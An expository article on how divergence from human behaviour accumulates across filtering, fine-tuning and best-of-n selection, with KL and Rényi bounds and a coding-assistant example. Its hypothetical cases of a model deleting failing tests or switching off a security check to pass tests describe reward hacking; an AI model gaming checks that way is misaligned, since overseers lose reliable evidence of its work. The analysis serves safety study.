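# How optimization adds up across data filtering, fine-tuning and selection at inference

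## The three stages and how departure from human behavior is measured

Optimizing an AI system means shifting it toward outputs that score well on some measure. Developers can do this by choosing which examples of human behavior a model learns from, by adjusting the model afterwards with rewards, and by having the finished model produce several answers and using only the one that scores best. Each step makes some outputs more common, and others rarer, than they are among the people the system first imitated. The size of the overall shift matters for safety because people have long experience with the results of ordinary human actions and much less with the results of heavily optimized ones.

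A company building an assistant to repair faulty software might start with records of programmers fixing bugs. In the first stage, it discards every record in which the repaired program still failed its tests and trains a model to imitate the rest. In the second stage, it optimizes that model against a score. It might use a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better-scoring options, or reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the third stage, at inference (when the model is in use), the assistant writes n candidate repairs for each bug and submits the one with the highest score.

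Real pipelines can be longer and less orderly. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes training a vision-language model for physical-world agents with reinforcement learning, then sampling four candidate lines of reasoning per question from the resulting model and filtering them down to about a million examples. An earlier checkpoint is then retrained on those examples, followed by a second round of reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts filtering followed by fine-tuning among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and notes that developers use it at several points in the pipeline.

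### The average and the maximum

For a given bug, the base distribution P0 gives the probability P0(x) that an unfiltered human programmer would produce the repair x. After some optimization, the system produces x with probability P(x). The density ratio P(x)/P0(x) is the factor by which x has become more or less likely. A ratio of 3 means that the system produces x three times as often as people do.

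The usual summary of all these ratios is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the outputs of the new system:

KL(P‖P0) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/P0(x)]

The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2. One bit equals ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose that half of all programmers fix a certain bug with a short patch and half with a long one, and that the trained model writes the short patch 90% of the time. The density ratios are 1.8 for the short patch and 0.2 for the long one, and the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). Suppose that for a different bug, one programmer in a thousand deletes the failing test instead of fixing the bug, and the model does this one time in ten. The KL divergence is 0.1 ln 100 +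 0.9 ln (0.9/0.999), which is also 0.37 nats.

The two changes have almost the same KL divergence, but most people would worry only about the second. They differ in their largest density ratio, which is 1.8 for the first and 100 for the second. The logarithm of this ratio is the maximum log ratio, which is 0.59 nats for the first change and 4.61 for the second. The KL divergence and the maximum log ratio are both Rényi divergences, a family that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys in detail. The KL divergence has order 1 and the maximum log ratio has order infinity. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the maximum log ratio is always at least as large as the KL divergence.

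Which measure a designer needs depends on what they are worried about. The average is a reasonable guide to whether a model still behaves broadly as it did. Lambert's book reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence between a model before and after fine-tuning predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. (They averaged over the old model's outputs, the reverse of the direction used here.) But the average can stay small while one rare output becomes a hundred times more likely, so it is the wrong measure if that output would be a disaster. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the related point that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

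Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", which is slightly misleading. KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped. It also violates the triangle inequality, so adding up the divergence measured at each stage can understate the total divergence from the starting distribution to the final one.

### What each operation does to its input

A filter discards every output that fails a test and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. If a fraction a of the outputs passes, each of those outputs becomes 1/a times as likely as before. Because this ratio is the same for all of them, the average and largest log ratios both equal ln(1/a). As van Erven and Harremoës observe, the Rényi divergence has this value at every order. If a quarter of the recorded repairs pass their tests, the filter's departure is ln 4, which is about 1.39 nats, or 2 bits.

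This figure describes the filtered records, and the model trained on them matches it only approximately. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that the learner sees only a sample of demonstrations rather than the whole distribution, and imitates even that sample imperfectly. The formulas for the other operations are idealized in much the same way. The pool also doesn't have to consist of human work. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reviews methods that fine-tune a model on those of its own outputs that pass a check, in some cases repeating the process several times. The same formula applies, but it then measures distance from the model's earlier behavior rather than from human behavior.

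The quantilizer is a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for agents whose goals leave out something their designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action might well cause one. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. The distribution could weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The ranking would then favor effective actions, and the weighting would keep bizarre ones rare.

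Carey writes q for the top-scoring fraction of actions that a quantilizer samples from, and proves that a q-quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as its starting distribution does. This cap also yields Taylor's bound on the expected cost of using a quantilizer. At q = 1 the agent imitates the starting distribution, and as q approaches zero it settles on the best-scoring action in that distribution.

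A quantilizer works in almost the same way as a filter, but it fixes the share q to keep instead of the pass mark. When scores are finely graded, its KL divergence is ln(1/q), just as for a filter. The divergence is lower when a single action straddles the cutoff. Suppose that three actions, from worst to best, have probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and that q is 0.05. The quantilizer chooses the best action with probability 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and the middle one with the remaining 0.2, a little over three times its original probability. The maximum log ratio is still ln 20, or 3.00 nats, but the KL divergence is 2.64 nats.

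It is less clear how to build a quantilizer for a large space of actions. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that the natural way to make one is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. Carey approximated quantilizers in three simulated games by filtering human demonstrations for the highest-scoring ones and training networks to imitate only those.

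KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the other option for the second stage, works by tilting instead of cutting. It takes in a reward r(x) and a reference policy π_ref, the distribution from which the stage measures its own departure. It then looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of departure. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use a penalty of this kind as of 2026. The penalty does real work. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the optimum puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. With it, the optimum is

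π(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt.

Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of ln [π(x)/π_ref(x)] − r(x)/β over outputs x of π. Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows that this average equals the KL divergence between π and the tilted distribution, minus ln Z. Since ln Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match, the best policy is the tilted distribution.

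The log density ratio of the tilt is r(x)/β − ln Z. Its average over the new model's outputs is the KL divergence, and its value at the highest reward is the maximum log ratio. In the two-patch example, a reward of 1 for the short patch and 0 for the long one, with β at about 0.46, moves the model from 50% short patches to 90%. A tilt never removes an output, and its density ratio has no cap as simple as 1/q. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a rare output with full reward can become almost e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, note that for policies of this exponential type the largest ratio can be exponentially large even when the average ratio is modest.

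In practice, training does not reach the exact optimum, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. Lambert's method is to generate text with the tuned model, compute the text's log probability under both the tuned and original models, and subtract one from the other.

Best-of-n, the last operation, draws n outputs from its input distribution and returns the one with the highest score. Give every output a rank u, the share of the input distribution that scores no higher. If scores are continuous, the ranks of ordinary draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only when all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That expression is the density ratio. It climbs from zero for the worst outputs to n for the very best. Its logarithm is ln n + (n−1) ln u, and because ln u averages −1/n among the winners, the KL divergence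 comes to

ln n − (n−1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when the scores are continuous and no two outputs share one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. It can be far above the true value for a model that keeps giving the same few answers. The density ratio is at most n even without these conditions, because best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's original probability.

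The divergence grows slowly, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

| Operation | What comes out | KL from its own input | Maximum log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with acceptance rate a | The outputs that pass, rescaled | ln(1/a) | ln(1/a) |
| q-quantilizer | A random pick from the top fraction q | at most ln(1/q) | at most ln(1/q) |
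| KL-regularized reinforcement learning | Input × exp(r/β)/Z | (average new reward)/β − ln Z | (highest reward)/β − ln Z |
| Best-of-n | The highest-scoring of n draws | ln n − (n−1)/n for continuous scores | at most ln n |

Methods with the same cap on the density ratio can have different KL divergences. Keeping the top quarter of outputs and taking the best of four both have a cap of 4, but the first has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats and the second 0.64. Equal KL divergences also don't imply equal amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did when optimizing the same kind of reward model, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how much the two methods optimize.

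### Proxy reward and true reward

The assistant's score is only a stand-in for what the company wants. A repair that no maintainer would accept can still pass every test. The proxy reward is the score a stage optimizes, and the true reward is the value that score is meant to represent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes selection by a learned proxy as standard practice, because answers to most real tasks can't be checked directly.

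Overoptimization is raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. In one of Carey's games, the true reward was for keeping a simulated hopping robot upright and moving forward, while the proxy was how far it leaned. The agent that maximized the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Gao and colleagues studied the effect in language models by using a large reward model in place of human judges and optimizing against smaller models trained on its labels. The scores it gave rose at first and later fell. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline under best-of-n to rare outputs. As the system draws more samples, more of them come from the tail of the distribution, where the proxy is more prone to error.

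### Where each figure starts

P1 is the distribution after filtering and imitation, P2 is the distribution after the second stage, and P3 is the distribution users see. The natural measure of change is KL(P1‖P0) for the filter, KL(P2‖P1) for the second stage, and KL(P3‖P2) for best-of-n.

Published work often measures KL from a model that has already been fine-tuned. According to Lambert, the reference model in reinforcement learning is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Gao and colleagues measured KL from a policy that had already gone through two passes of training on human demonstrations. The term "base policy" can mislead in the theory of best-of-n, because the model Huang and colleagues call by that name may already have been fine-tuned on human feedback.

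Suppose that the software company accepts a quarter of its records, uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and then takes the best of four outputs. Its engineers could report 1.39 nats for the filter, 2.30 for the quantilizer and 0.64 for the final selection. The company wants to know how far the assistant has moved from the people it learned from, which is KL(P3‖P0) on average and the largest value of P3(x)/P0(x) in the worst case. None of the three numbers measures this, because only the first is measured from human programmers, and it describes the model before two further stages change it. The last number describes what customers receive, but it is measured from the quantilized model.

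## How departures combine when stages are chained

The software company's engineers have three KL divergences, each measured from a different starting point, and want one figure measured from human programmers. For a single output, combining the stages is easy. If the filter makes a certain repair 4 times as likely as it was among people, and the quantilizer then makes it 10 times as likely as it was after the filter, it has become 40 times as likely overall. Density ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

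ln [P2(x)/P0(x)] = ln [P2(x)/P1(x)] + ln [P1(x)/P0(x)]

This holds for every output the system can produce, whatever the stages do, and it extends to any number of stages.

The difficulty starts with averaging. KL(P2‖P0) averages the log ratio over the outputs of P2, so the right-hand side needs the same average:

KL(P2‖P0) = KL(P2‖P1) + E_P2[ln (P1/P0)]

Here E_P2 is the average over outputs drawn from P2. The first term on the right is the second stage's own KL divergence. The other term, the cross term, differs from KL(P1‖P0), which the engineers already have, only in that it averages over the model's outputs after the second stage instead of the first.

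If the second stage favors outputs that the first made more common, the cross term is larger than KL(P1‖P0), and the total is larger than the sum of the two stages. If the second stage favors outputs that the first made rarer, the total is smaller than the sum and can even be zero. In the earlier two-patch example, training raised the share of short patches from 50% to 90%, a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. A second stage that brings the share back to 50% has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. The stages sum to 0.88 nats, but the cross term is −0.51, so the total is zero and the final model behaves exactly as people do.

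### A small sum and a large total

For safety, the worrying case is when the sum of the stages' departures is lower than the total departure. Suppose one human repair in a million switches off a security check to make a failing test pass. The model does this 1% of the time after the first stage and 20% after the second.

| | Probability of switching off the check | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum log ratio (nats) |
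|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.21 |
| Second stage | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| Sum of the stages | | 0.51 | 12.21 |
| Start to finish | 0.000001 to 0.2 | 2.26 | 12.21 |

The total KL divergence is more than four times the sum of the stages' separate divergences. The first stage made the behavior 10,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 9.21. KL divergence averages log ratios over the model's outputs, and only 1% of outputs showed the behavior after that stage, so this ratio contributed only 0.09 nats. In the final system 20% of outputs show it, and the same ratio contributes 1.84 nats. The KL divergence measured after the first stage is therefore small, even though most of the departure happened in that stage.

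(The table sorts all repairs into two groups and assumes that the stages leave the proportions within each group alone. If they don't, the true KL divergences are higher, since merging outputs into groups can never raise a KL divergence.)

The total KL divergence can grow without bound as the starting behavior gets rarer, even if the divergence of each stage stays the same. For example, a behavior might start with a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, rise to 0.001 after the first stage, and reach 0.113 after the second. The two stages again have divergences of 0.08 and 0.43 nats, but the total is now 9.8 nats. A starting probability of 10⁻³⁹ is ordinary for a particular piece of text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a string of thirty tokens with a one-in-twenty chance each has about that probability.

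Some families of distributions are better behaved. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, worked out the largest total that two steps can produce when all three distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped). For small steps with KL divergences ε₁ and ε₂ it is approximately

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂)

which is twice the sum when the steps are equal. An earlier bound had been 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), or four times the sum. Shifting a bell curve sideways is enough to show where the excess comes from. Moving the mean by one standard deviation has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Moving it by another standard deviation in the same direction has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats again, but the curve is now two standard deviations from where it began, and the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the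 total is 2 nats.

For larger steps, the worst case is a pair of stages that each widen the curve. Xiao and colleagues give an exact formula for it. Two steps of 0.5 nats can produce a total departure of up to 3.30 nats, which happens when each step multiplies the variance by about 3.15. This holds in any number of dimensions. The limit is somewhat reassuring for systems whose outputs are close to Gaussian, such as a robot controller that adds Gaussian noise to its movements. For text, the two-group example applies instead.

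### Sums that do hold

People who work with these quantities are used to adding them, which is correct in other settings. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level analysis of models before and after reinforcement learning, uses a standard decomposition in which the KL divergence between two models over whole texts equals the sum of their divergences at each token, provided that each term is averaged over preceding text written by the new model. The sum is exact because only two models are involved and every average is taken over the same model's text.

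Privacy research has a similar rule. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of what an algorithm publishes. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines a version using Rényi divergence and shows that the limits add, so publishing the results of two algorithms with limits ε₁ and ε₂ has a limit of ε₁ + ε₂. This lets researchers divide a total privacy budget among several results. But each new result is published alongside the earlier ones, and the comparison is always between the same two datasets. In a training pipeline, each stage replaces the previous distribution, and the next stage's departure is measured from the replacement. A "KL budget" divided among the stages therefore doesn't cap the total as a privacy budget does.

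Subtracting cumulative KL divergences to find one stage's divergence is no more reliable than adding the stages' divergences to find the total. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn and reports KL divergence from that fixed starting model. On the first task, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the divergence under one training method was 0.206 after the Countdown stage, 0.436 after mathematics, 0.536 after chemistry and 0.551 after a set of yes-or-no questions. These are totals, which is what a designer wants, although the starting model had already been tuned to follow instructions. But the rise of 0.230 during the mathematics stage is not that stage's own KL divergence. In the security example, the total rises by 2.18 nats during a stage whose own KL divergence is 0.43.

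### Bounds that survive chaining

The maximum log ratio behaves much better than the average. No output can have a combined log ratio higher than the largest from the first stage plus the largest from the second. So

maximum log ratio of P2 from P0 ≤ (maximum for the first stage) + (maximum for the second stage)

which is to say that caps on the density ratio multiply. If one stage makes nothing more than 4 times as likely, and the next makes nothing more than 10 times as likely, then together they make nothing more than 40 times as likely. There is no average in this argument, so it doesn't matter which outputs the later stage favors. What the product guarantees about harm is the subject of a later section, "What the total departure does to a safety guarantee".

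The product is an upper bound, and the true maximum equals it only if some output gets the largest boost at both stages. This happens in the security example, so the last column of the table adds up exactly.

Often a designer knows the last stage's KL divergence but has no useful cap on it, as with most reinforcement learning. There is still a valid bound on the total, as long as the designer has a stricter measure than KL for the earlier stage. For any positive number s,

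KL(P2‖P0) ≤ (1 + 1/s) · KL(P2‖P1) + D₁₊ₛ(P1‖P0)

where D₁₊ₛ is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + s:

D₁₊ₛ(P1‖P0) = (1/s) · ln Σ P1(x) · [P1(x)/P0(x)]ˢ

Raising the ratio to the power s gives more weight than the KL divergence does to rare, heavily boosted outputs, which are the ones a later stage might make common.

The proof takes only a few lines. Write r(x) for P1(x)/P0(x), and take the average over P2 of

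ln [P1(x) · r(x)ˢ / P2(x)]

Splitting up the logarithm shows that this average equals s times the cross term, minus KL(P2‖P1). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Averaging P1(x) · r(x)ˢ / P2(x) over P2 cancels the P2 in the denominator and leaves a sum of P1(x) · r(x)ˢ, whose logarithm is at most s · D₁₊ₛ(P1‖P0). Therefore

s · E_P2[ln (P1/P0)] − KL(P2‖P1) ≤ s · D₁₊ₛ(P1‖P0)

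Dividing by s gives an upper limit on the cross term, and putting that limit into the chaining identity gives the bound.

The bound above is a rearrangement of a more general theorem by Van Erven and Harremoës, which presents Rényi divergence as a trade-off between two KL divergences. Mironov instead uses Hölder's inequality to derive a family of such inequalities, and calls the result a weak triangle inequality. The bound is the limiting case of this family in which the divergence on the left becomes KL.

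The choice of s is a trade-off between a heavy multiplier on the later stage, when s is small, and a stricter measure of the earlier stage, when s is large. In the security example, the bound is 5.47 nats at s = 1, 2.66 at s = 0.5 and 2.26 at s = 0.35, the last of which equals the true total to two decimals. As s goes to infinity, the bound becomes the later stage's KL divergence plus the earlier stage's maximum log ratio, which is 9.64 nats in this example.

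By the theorem in van Erven and Harremoës, the bound is exact when P2 is proportional to P1(x) · r(x)ˢ, so that the second stage moves further in the same direction as the first. This is an exponential tilt with the first stage's log ratio as the reward, and the next section covers tilts in general. Of all the second stages with a given KL divergence, this kind ends up furthest from P0.

The Rényi term is hard to measure. At s = 1, an engineer would estimate it from the average density ratio over outputs sampled from P1. In the security example, the true average is about 101, and 100 of that comes from the 1% of outputs that switch off the check. A sample of 50 outputs has a 61% chance of including none of these, and the estimated divergence would then be about zero instead of 4.61 nats. The bound is therefore most useful when the Rényi term can be derived from theory, as it can for filters,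 quantilizers and best-of-n.

### Exact addition after a hard cut

Filters are the easiest case, because every survivor has the same density ratio, 1/a, where a is the acceptance rate. Whatever a later stage does, it can only choose among survivors, and the average of a constant is that constant. The cross term is therefore ln(1/a), which is also the filter's own KL divergence, and

KL(P2‖P0) = KL(P2‖P1) + ln(1/a)

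with no error at all. The later stage could be reinforcement learning, best-of-n or another filter, and it could use a completely different score.

The same is true of a quantilizer whose scores are fine enough that no action straddles the cutoff. If an action does straddle it, the cap of 1/q still holds, so KL(P2‖P1) + ln(1/q) is an upper bound on the total.

Suppose the company's pipeline keeps the top quarter of its records, quantilizes at 10%, and takes the best of 16 outputs instead of the best of four.

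| Stage | KL from the stage before (nats) | Cap on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top quarter | 1.39 | 4 |
| Quantilize at 10% | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 16 |
| Whole pipeline | 5.52 | 640 |

The KL divergences add exactly because the first two stages are hard cuts and the soft one comes last. The total is 5.52 rather than 5.53 because the three parts are rounded. The cap of 640 corresponds to a maximum log ratio of 6.46 nats, so a repair that one human programmer in 10,000 would write could make up at most 6.4% of what the assistant submits.

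If all three stages rank repairs by the same score, the two cuts leave the top 2.5% of human repairs. The best of 16 draws from that group beats, on average, 16/17 of the group, so a typical submission ranks in about the top 0.15% of human repairs.

The order of the stages affects the total KL divergence. Suppose the company runs the same three operations backwards with one score: best-of-16 first, then the 10% quantilizer, then the filter for the top quarter. Each stage has the same KL divergence from the stage before it as in the table, and the cap is still 640, but the total is 6.45 nats instead of 5.52. Best-of-16 raises the probability of the highest-ranked outputs the most, by a factor close to 16, and the two cuts then discard everything else. The log ratio for best-of-16 averages 1.84 nats over all the outputs of that stage, but almost ln 16, or 2.77 nats, over those that survive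 the cuts.

The gap can be much wider. If a filter after the security example's first stage kept only the repairs that switch off the check, the filter's KL divergence would be ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Adding the first stage's 0.08 gives 4.69 nats, but the true total is ln 1,000,000, or 13.82 nats.

All of this assumes that the trained model reproduces the filtered distribution exactly. Carey's point that the learner sees only a sample matters more once later stages build on the learner's errors. Suppose 1,000 records survive the filter, and one of them is a bizarre repair that a human would write once in a million times. A model that copies the records faithfully will produce this repair once in a thousand times. Its density ratio is then 1,000, whereas the idealized filter allows only 4.

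That error adds less than 0.01 nats to the first stage's KL divergence, and probably nobody would notice it. But the quantilizer and best-of-16 can multiply it by another 160, so the repair could make up 16% of the assistant's submissions, compared with 0.064% under the ideal cap. The figure of 640 describes the design, and whether the trained system stays within it has to be measured.

### Selecting by rank and selecting by threshold

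Running a filter with a fixed pass mark a second time has no effect. Every repair left after the first run has already passed the tests, so the second run accepts all of them, and its KL divergence is ln 1 = 0.

A quantilizer selects by rank, and each pass ranks only what the previous pass kept. Two passes with fractions q₁ and q₂ on the same score are therefore equivalent to one pass with q₁q₂. For example, taking the top tenth twice leaves the top hundredth. Each pass at 10% multiplies the cap by 10 and adds 2.30 nats, and three such passes are equivalent to one with q = 0.001.

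The effect of repeating a selection step depends on whether its threshold is fixed or relative. "Keep every repair that scores above 0.8" has no further effect after the first application, if the model only reproduces what survived. "Keep the best quarter of the latest batch" tightens selection every time it is applied. A fixed threshold also compounds when the test is unreliable. If a bad repair passes a flaky test suite half the time, each rerun halves the number of bad repairs relative to good ones.

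Best-of-n also selects outputs by rank. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that best-of-n is unchanged if the reward is rescaled in a way that preserves the order of outputs. They conjecture that this makes it more robust to flaws in the reward. Selecting by rank also means that best-of-n selects just as strongly when the remaining differences in score are tiny, so a repair scoring 0.992 always beats one scoring 0.991, just as it would beat one scoring 0.1.

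### Best-of-n applied to best-of-m

Suppose a model already behaves like best-of-m, perhaps because its developers trained it to imitate best-of-m outputs, and the company then takes the best of n samples from it using the same score. Let u again be an output's rank in the original distribution. The best of m original draws has a rank of at most u with probability uᵐ. The best of n samples from the model has a rank of at most u only if all n do, which has probability (uᵐ)ⁿ = uⁿᵐ. This is the distribution for the best of nm original draws. Similarly, if n groups of m players each send their strongest player to a final, the strongest finalist is the strongest of all nm players.

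The total KL divergence is therefore ln(nm) − (nm−1)/nm. The two stages measured separately give ln m − (m−1)/m and ln n − (n−1)/n. Subtracting the sum from the total leaves

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m)

which is positive whenever n and m are both above 1. For two rounds of best-of-16 the stages sum to 3.67 nats, and the total is 4.55.

The cross term accounts for the difference. The first round's log ratio at rank u is ln m + (m−1) ln u. On average, ln u is −1/m among the first round's winners but −1/(nm) among the final winners, which rank closer to the top. With m = n = 16, the first round contributes 1.84 nats when measured on its own winners and 2.71 nats on the final winners.

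With two rounds the shortfall is always less than one nat, but it builds up over many rounds. Sessa and colleagues deliberately compound rounds in BOND, a method that trains a model to produce in a single sample what best-of-N would have selected. A large N makes the method more sensitive to errors in estimating ranks, and drawing enough samples takes more compute. The iterative version therefore uses a small n, such as 2, and periodically replaces the model it samples from with the newly trained one. M ideal rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) similarly describes iteration as a way to exceed the limit of a single round of distillation.

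When best-of-2 is applied ten times in a row, each round has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the one before, and the ten sum to 1.93 nats. But the final model is equivalent to best-of-1,024, whose KL divergence from the original is 5.93 nats. An engineer who looked at each round separately would therefore underestimate the total change.

Everything so far has assumed that both rounds use the same score. The result is different when the scores differ, even though the stage figures do not change:

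| Score used in the second best-of-16 | Sum of the stages (nats) | KL from the start (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 3.67 | 4.55 | 256 |
| Unrelated to the first | 3.67 | 3.67 | 256 |
| Exact reverse of the first | 3.67 | 1.44 | about 7 |

In the middle row, an output's rank on one score gives no information about its rank on the other, for example because one measures speed and the other readability. The second round does not change the first score's distribution, and the KL divergences add. In the last row, the second round picks the worst of 16 by the first score and undoes much of what the first round did. Real reward models presumably fall between the first two rows, since developers usually build successive scores to measure overlapping ideas of quality.

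The first row is the worst case, because no second stage with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats can move a best-of-16 model further from its starting point than a second best-of-16 on the same score. Mroueh gives a formula for the Rényi divergence of best-of-n at every order, and for n = 16 at order 17 it is 2.60 nats. Setting s = 16 in the Rényi bound then gives (17/16) × 1.84 + 2.60 = 4.55 nats, which is exactly the total for two rounds on one score.

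The KL figures in this part depend on the formula for continuous scores, but the equivalence between repeated rounds and one large round doesn't, as the exact best-of-n distribution derived by Beirami and colleagues shows. In their example of a model with two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of samples. A second round of best-of-16 would change almost nothing, because the first round already selects the better answer all but one time in 65,536.

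Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula overstates the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. The error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if δ is under about 1 in 5,000 for best-of-16, or under about 1 in 1.3 million for the best-of-256 that two rounds produce. Long pieces of code will usually meet the stricter condition, but one-line fixes often won't, and for them 4.55 nats is only an upper limit on the total.

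## What happens when several reward-weighted stages follow one another

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is easier to chain than best-of-n, because it multiplies each probability by an exponential, and multiplying exponentials just adds their exponents. Suppose the software company tunes its assistant twice, first on a reward r1 for passing tests and then on a reward r2 for readable code, with penalties β1 and β2. (To keep the formulas short, tuning starts directly from P0.) Ideally, the first stage produces

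P1(x) ∝ P0(x) · exp(r1(x)/β1)

where ∝ leaves out the normalizing constant Z. The second stage takes P1 as its reference policy and tilts again:

P2(x) ∝ P0(x) · exp(r1(x)/β1 + r2(x)/β2)

The two stages amount to a single tilt with a combined reward, and swapping them leaves the final model unchanged. If both use the same reward, the inverse penalties 1/β add, so two rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.05, and k rounds at β are equivalent to one at β/k. Some papers, such as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), write the penalty as 1/β, in which case the β values themselves add. (A tilt followed by best-of-n doesn't combine this neatly, and "Best-of-n on a model that has already been optimized" covers that case.)

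*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the same formula for three stages of increasing difficulty, each using the previous stage's model as its reference. By this formula, the final model is weighted by all three rewards, so its KL divergence from the base model doesn't return to zero when the reference is reset. The paper's claim that resetting the reference prevents KL divergence from accumulating across stages is therefore true only of the divergence from the newest reference, which does return to zero at each reset.

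These results describe the ideal optimum, and real training can behave differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the β/k rule and tests it on summarizing Reddit posts. Repeatedly resetting the reference gave better summaries, as scored by a larger reward model, than any single penalty tried with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues think the long training between resets settles the model in regions where the reward is more accurate.

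It is also hard to tell from the reward how close training came to the ideal tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* shows that a model's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from that tilt. At β = 0.01, a shortfall of only 0.01 means a KL divergence of 1 nat.

### The excess over the sum of the stages

For a tilt, the cross term from the previous section has a simple meaning. It differs from the first stage's own KL divergence only in averaging the log ratio, r1(x)/β1 − ln Z1, over P2 instead of P1. The constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the total exceeds the sum of the two stages by

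(average r1 under P2 − average r1 under P1) / β1

The excess equals the change in the first stage's average reward during the second stage, divided by the first stage's penalty, β1. Suppose β1 is 0.1. If tuning for readability raises the average test score from 0.60 to 0.65, the total is 0.5 nats more than the sum. If the score falls to 0.55 instead, the total is 0.5 nats less. This holds for any kind of second stage, as long as the first reached its ideal tilt.

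If the rewards are Gaussian, the excess depends only on the stages' KL divergences and the correlation between the rewards. Write s1 for r1/β1 and s2 for r2/β2, and suppose that over the outputs of P0 they are jointly Gaussian, with standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation ρ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(s1) raises the mean of s1 by σ1² and leaves its spread alone. The log of the normalizing constant is the original mean plus σ1²/2. Subtracting it from the new mean gives the KL divergence of the first stage:

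K1 = σ1²/2

The first tilt also moves the mean of s2, by ρσ1σ2, but not its spread, so the second stage's own divergence is K2 = σ2²/2 whatever the first stage did. The combined tilt uses s1 + s2, which has variance σ1² + σ2² + 2ρσ1σ2. Half of this is the total, and since σ1σ2 = 2√(K1K2),

KL(P2‖P0) = K1 + K2 + 2ρ√(K1K2)

Two stages of 2 nats each therefore add up to 8 nats if they use the same reward, 6 if their rewards have a correlation of 0.5, 4 if the rewards are uncorrelated, and 0 if they are exactly opposed. Engineers measuring each stage separately would get 2 nats per stage in all four cases.

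When the stages share a reward, the formula simplifies to √K = √K1 + √K2, so the square roots of the KL divergences add. A stage of K nats raises the average reward by √(2K) standard deviations. Further stages on the same reward move the average further in the same direction, like the shifted bell curve in the previous section, so k equal stages produce k² times the KL divergence of one. One stage of 2 nats moves a typical output to two standard deviations above the original average, which about one in 44 of the original outputs reach. A second moves it to four standard deviations, which about one in 31,600 reach.

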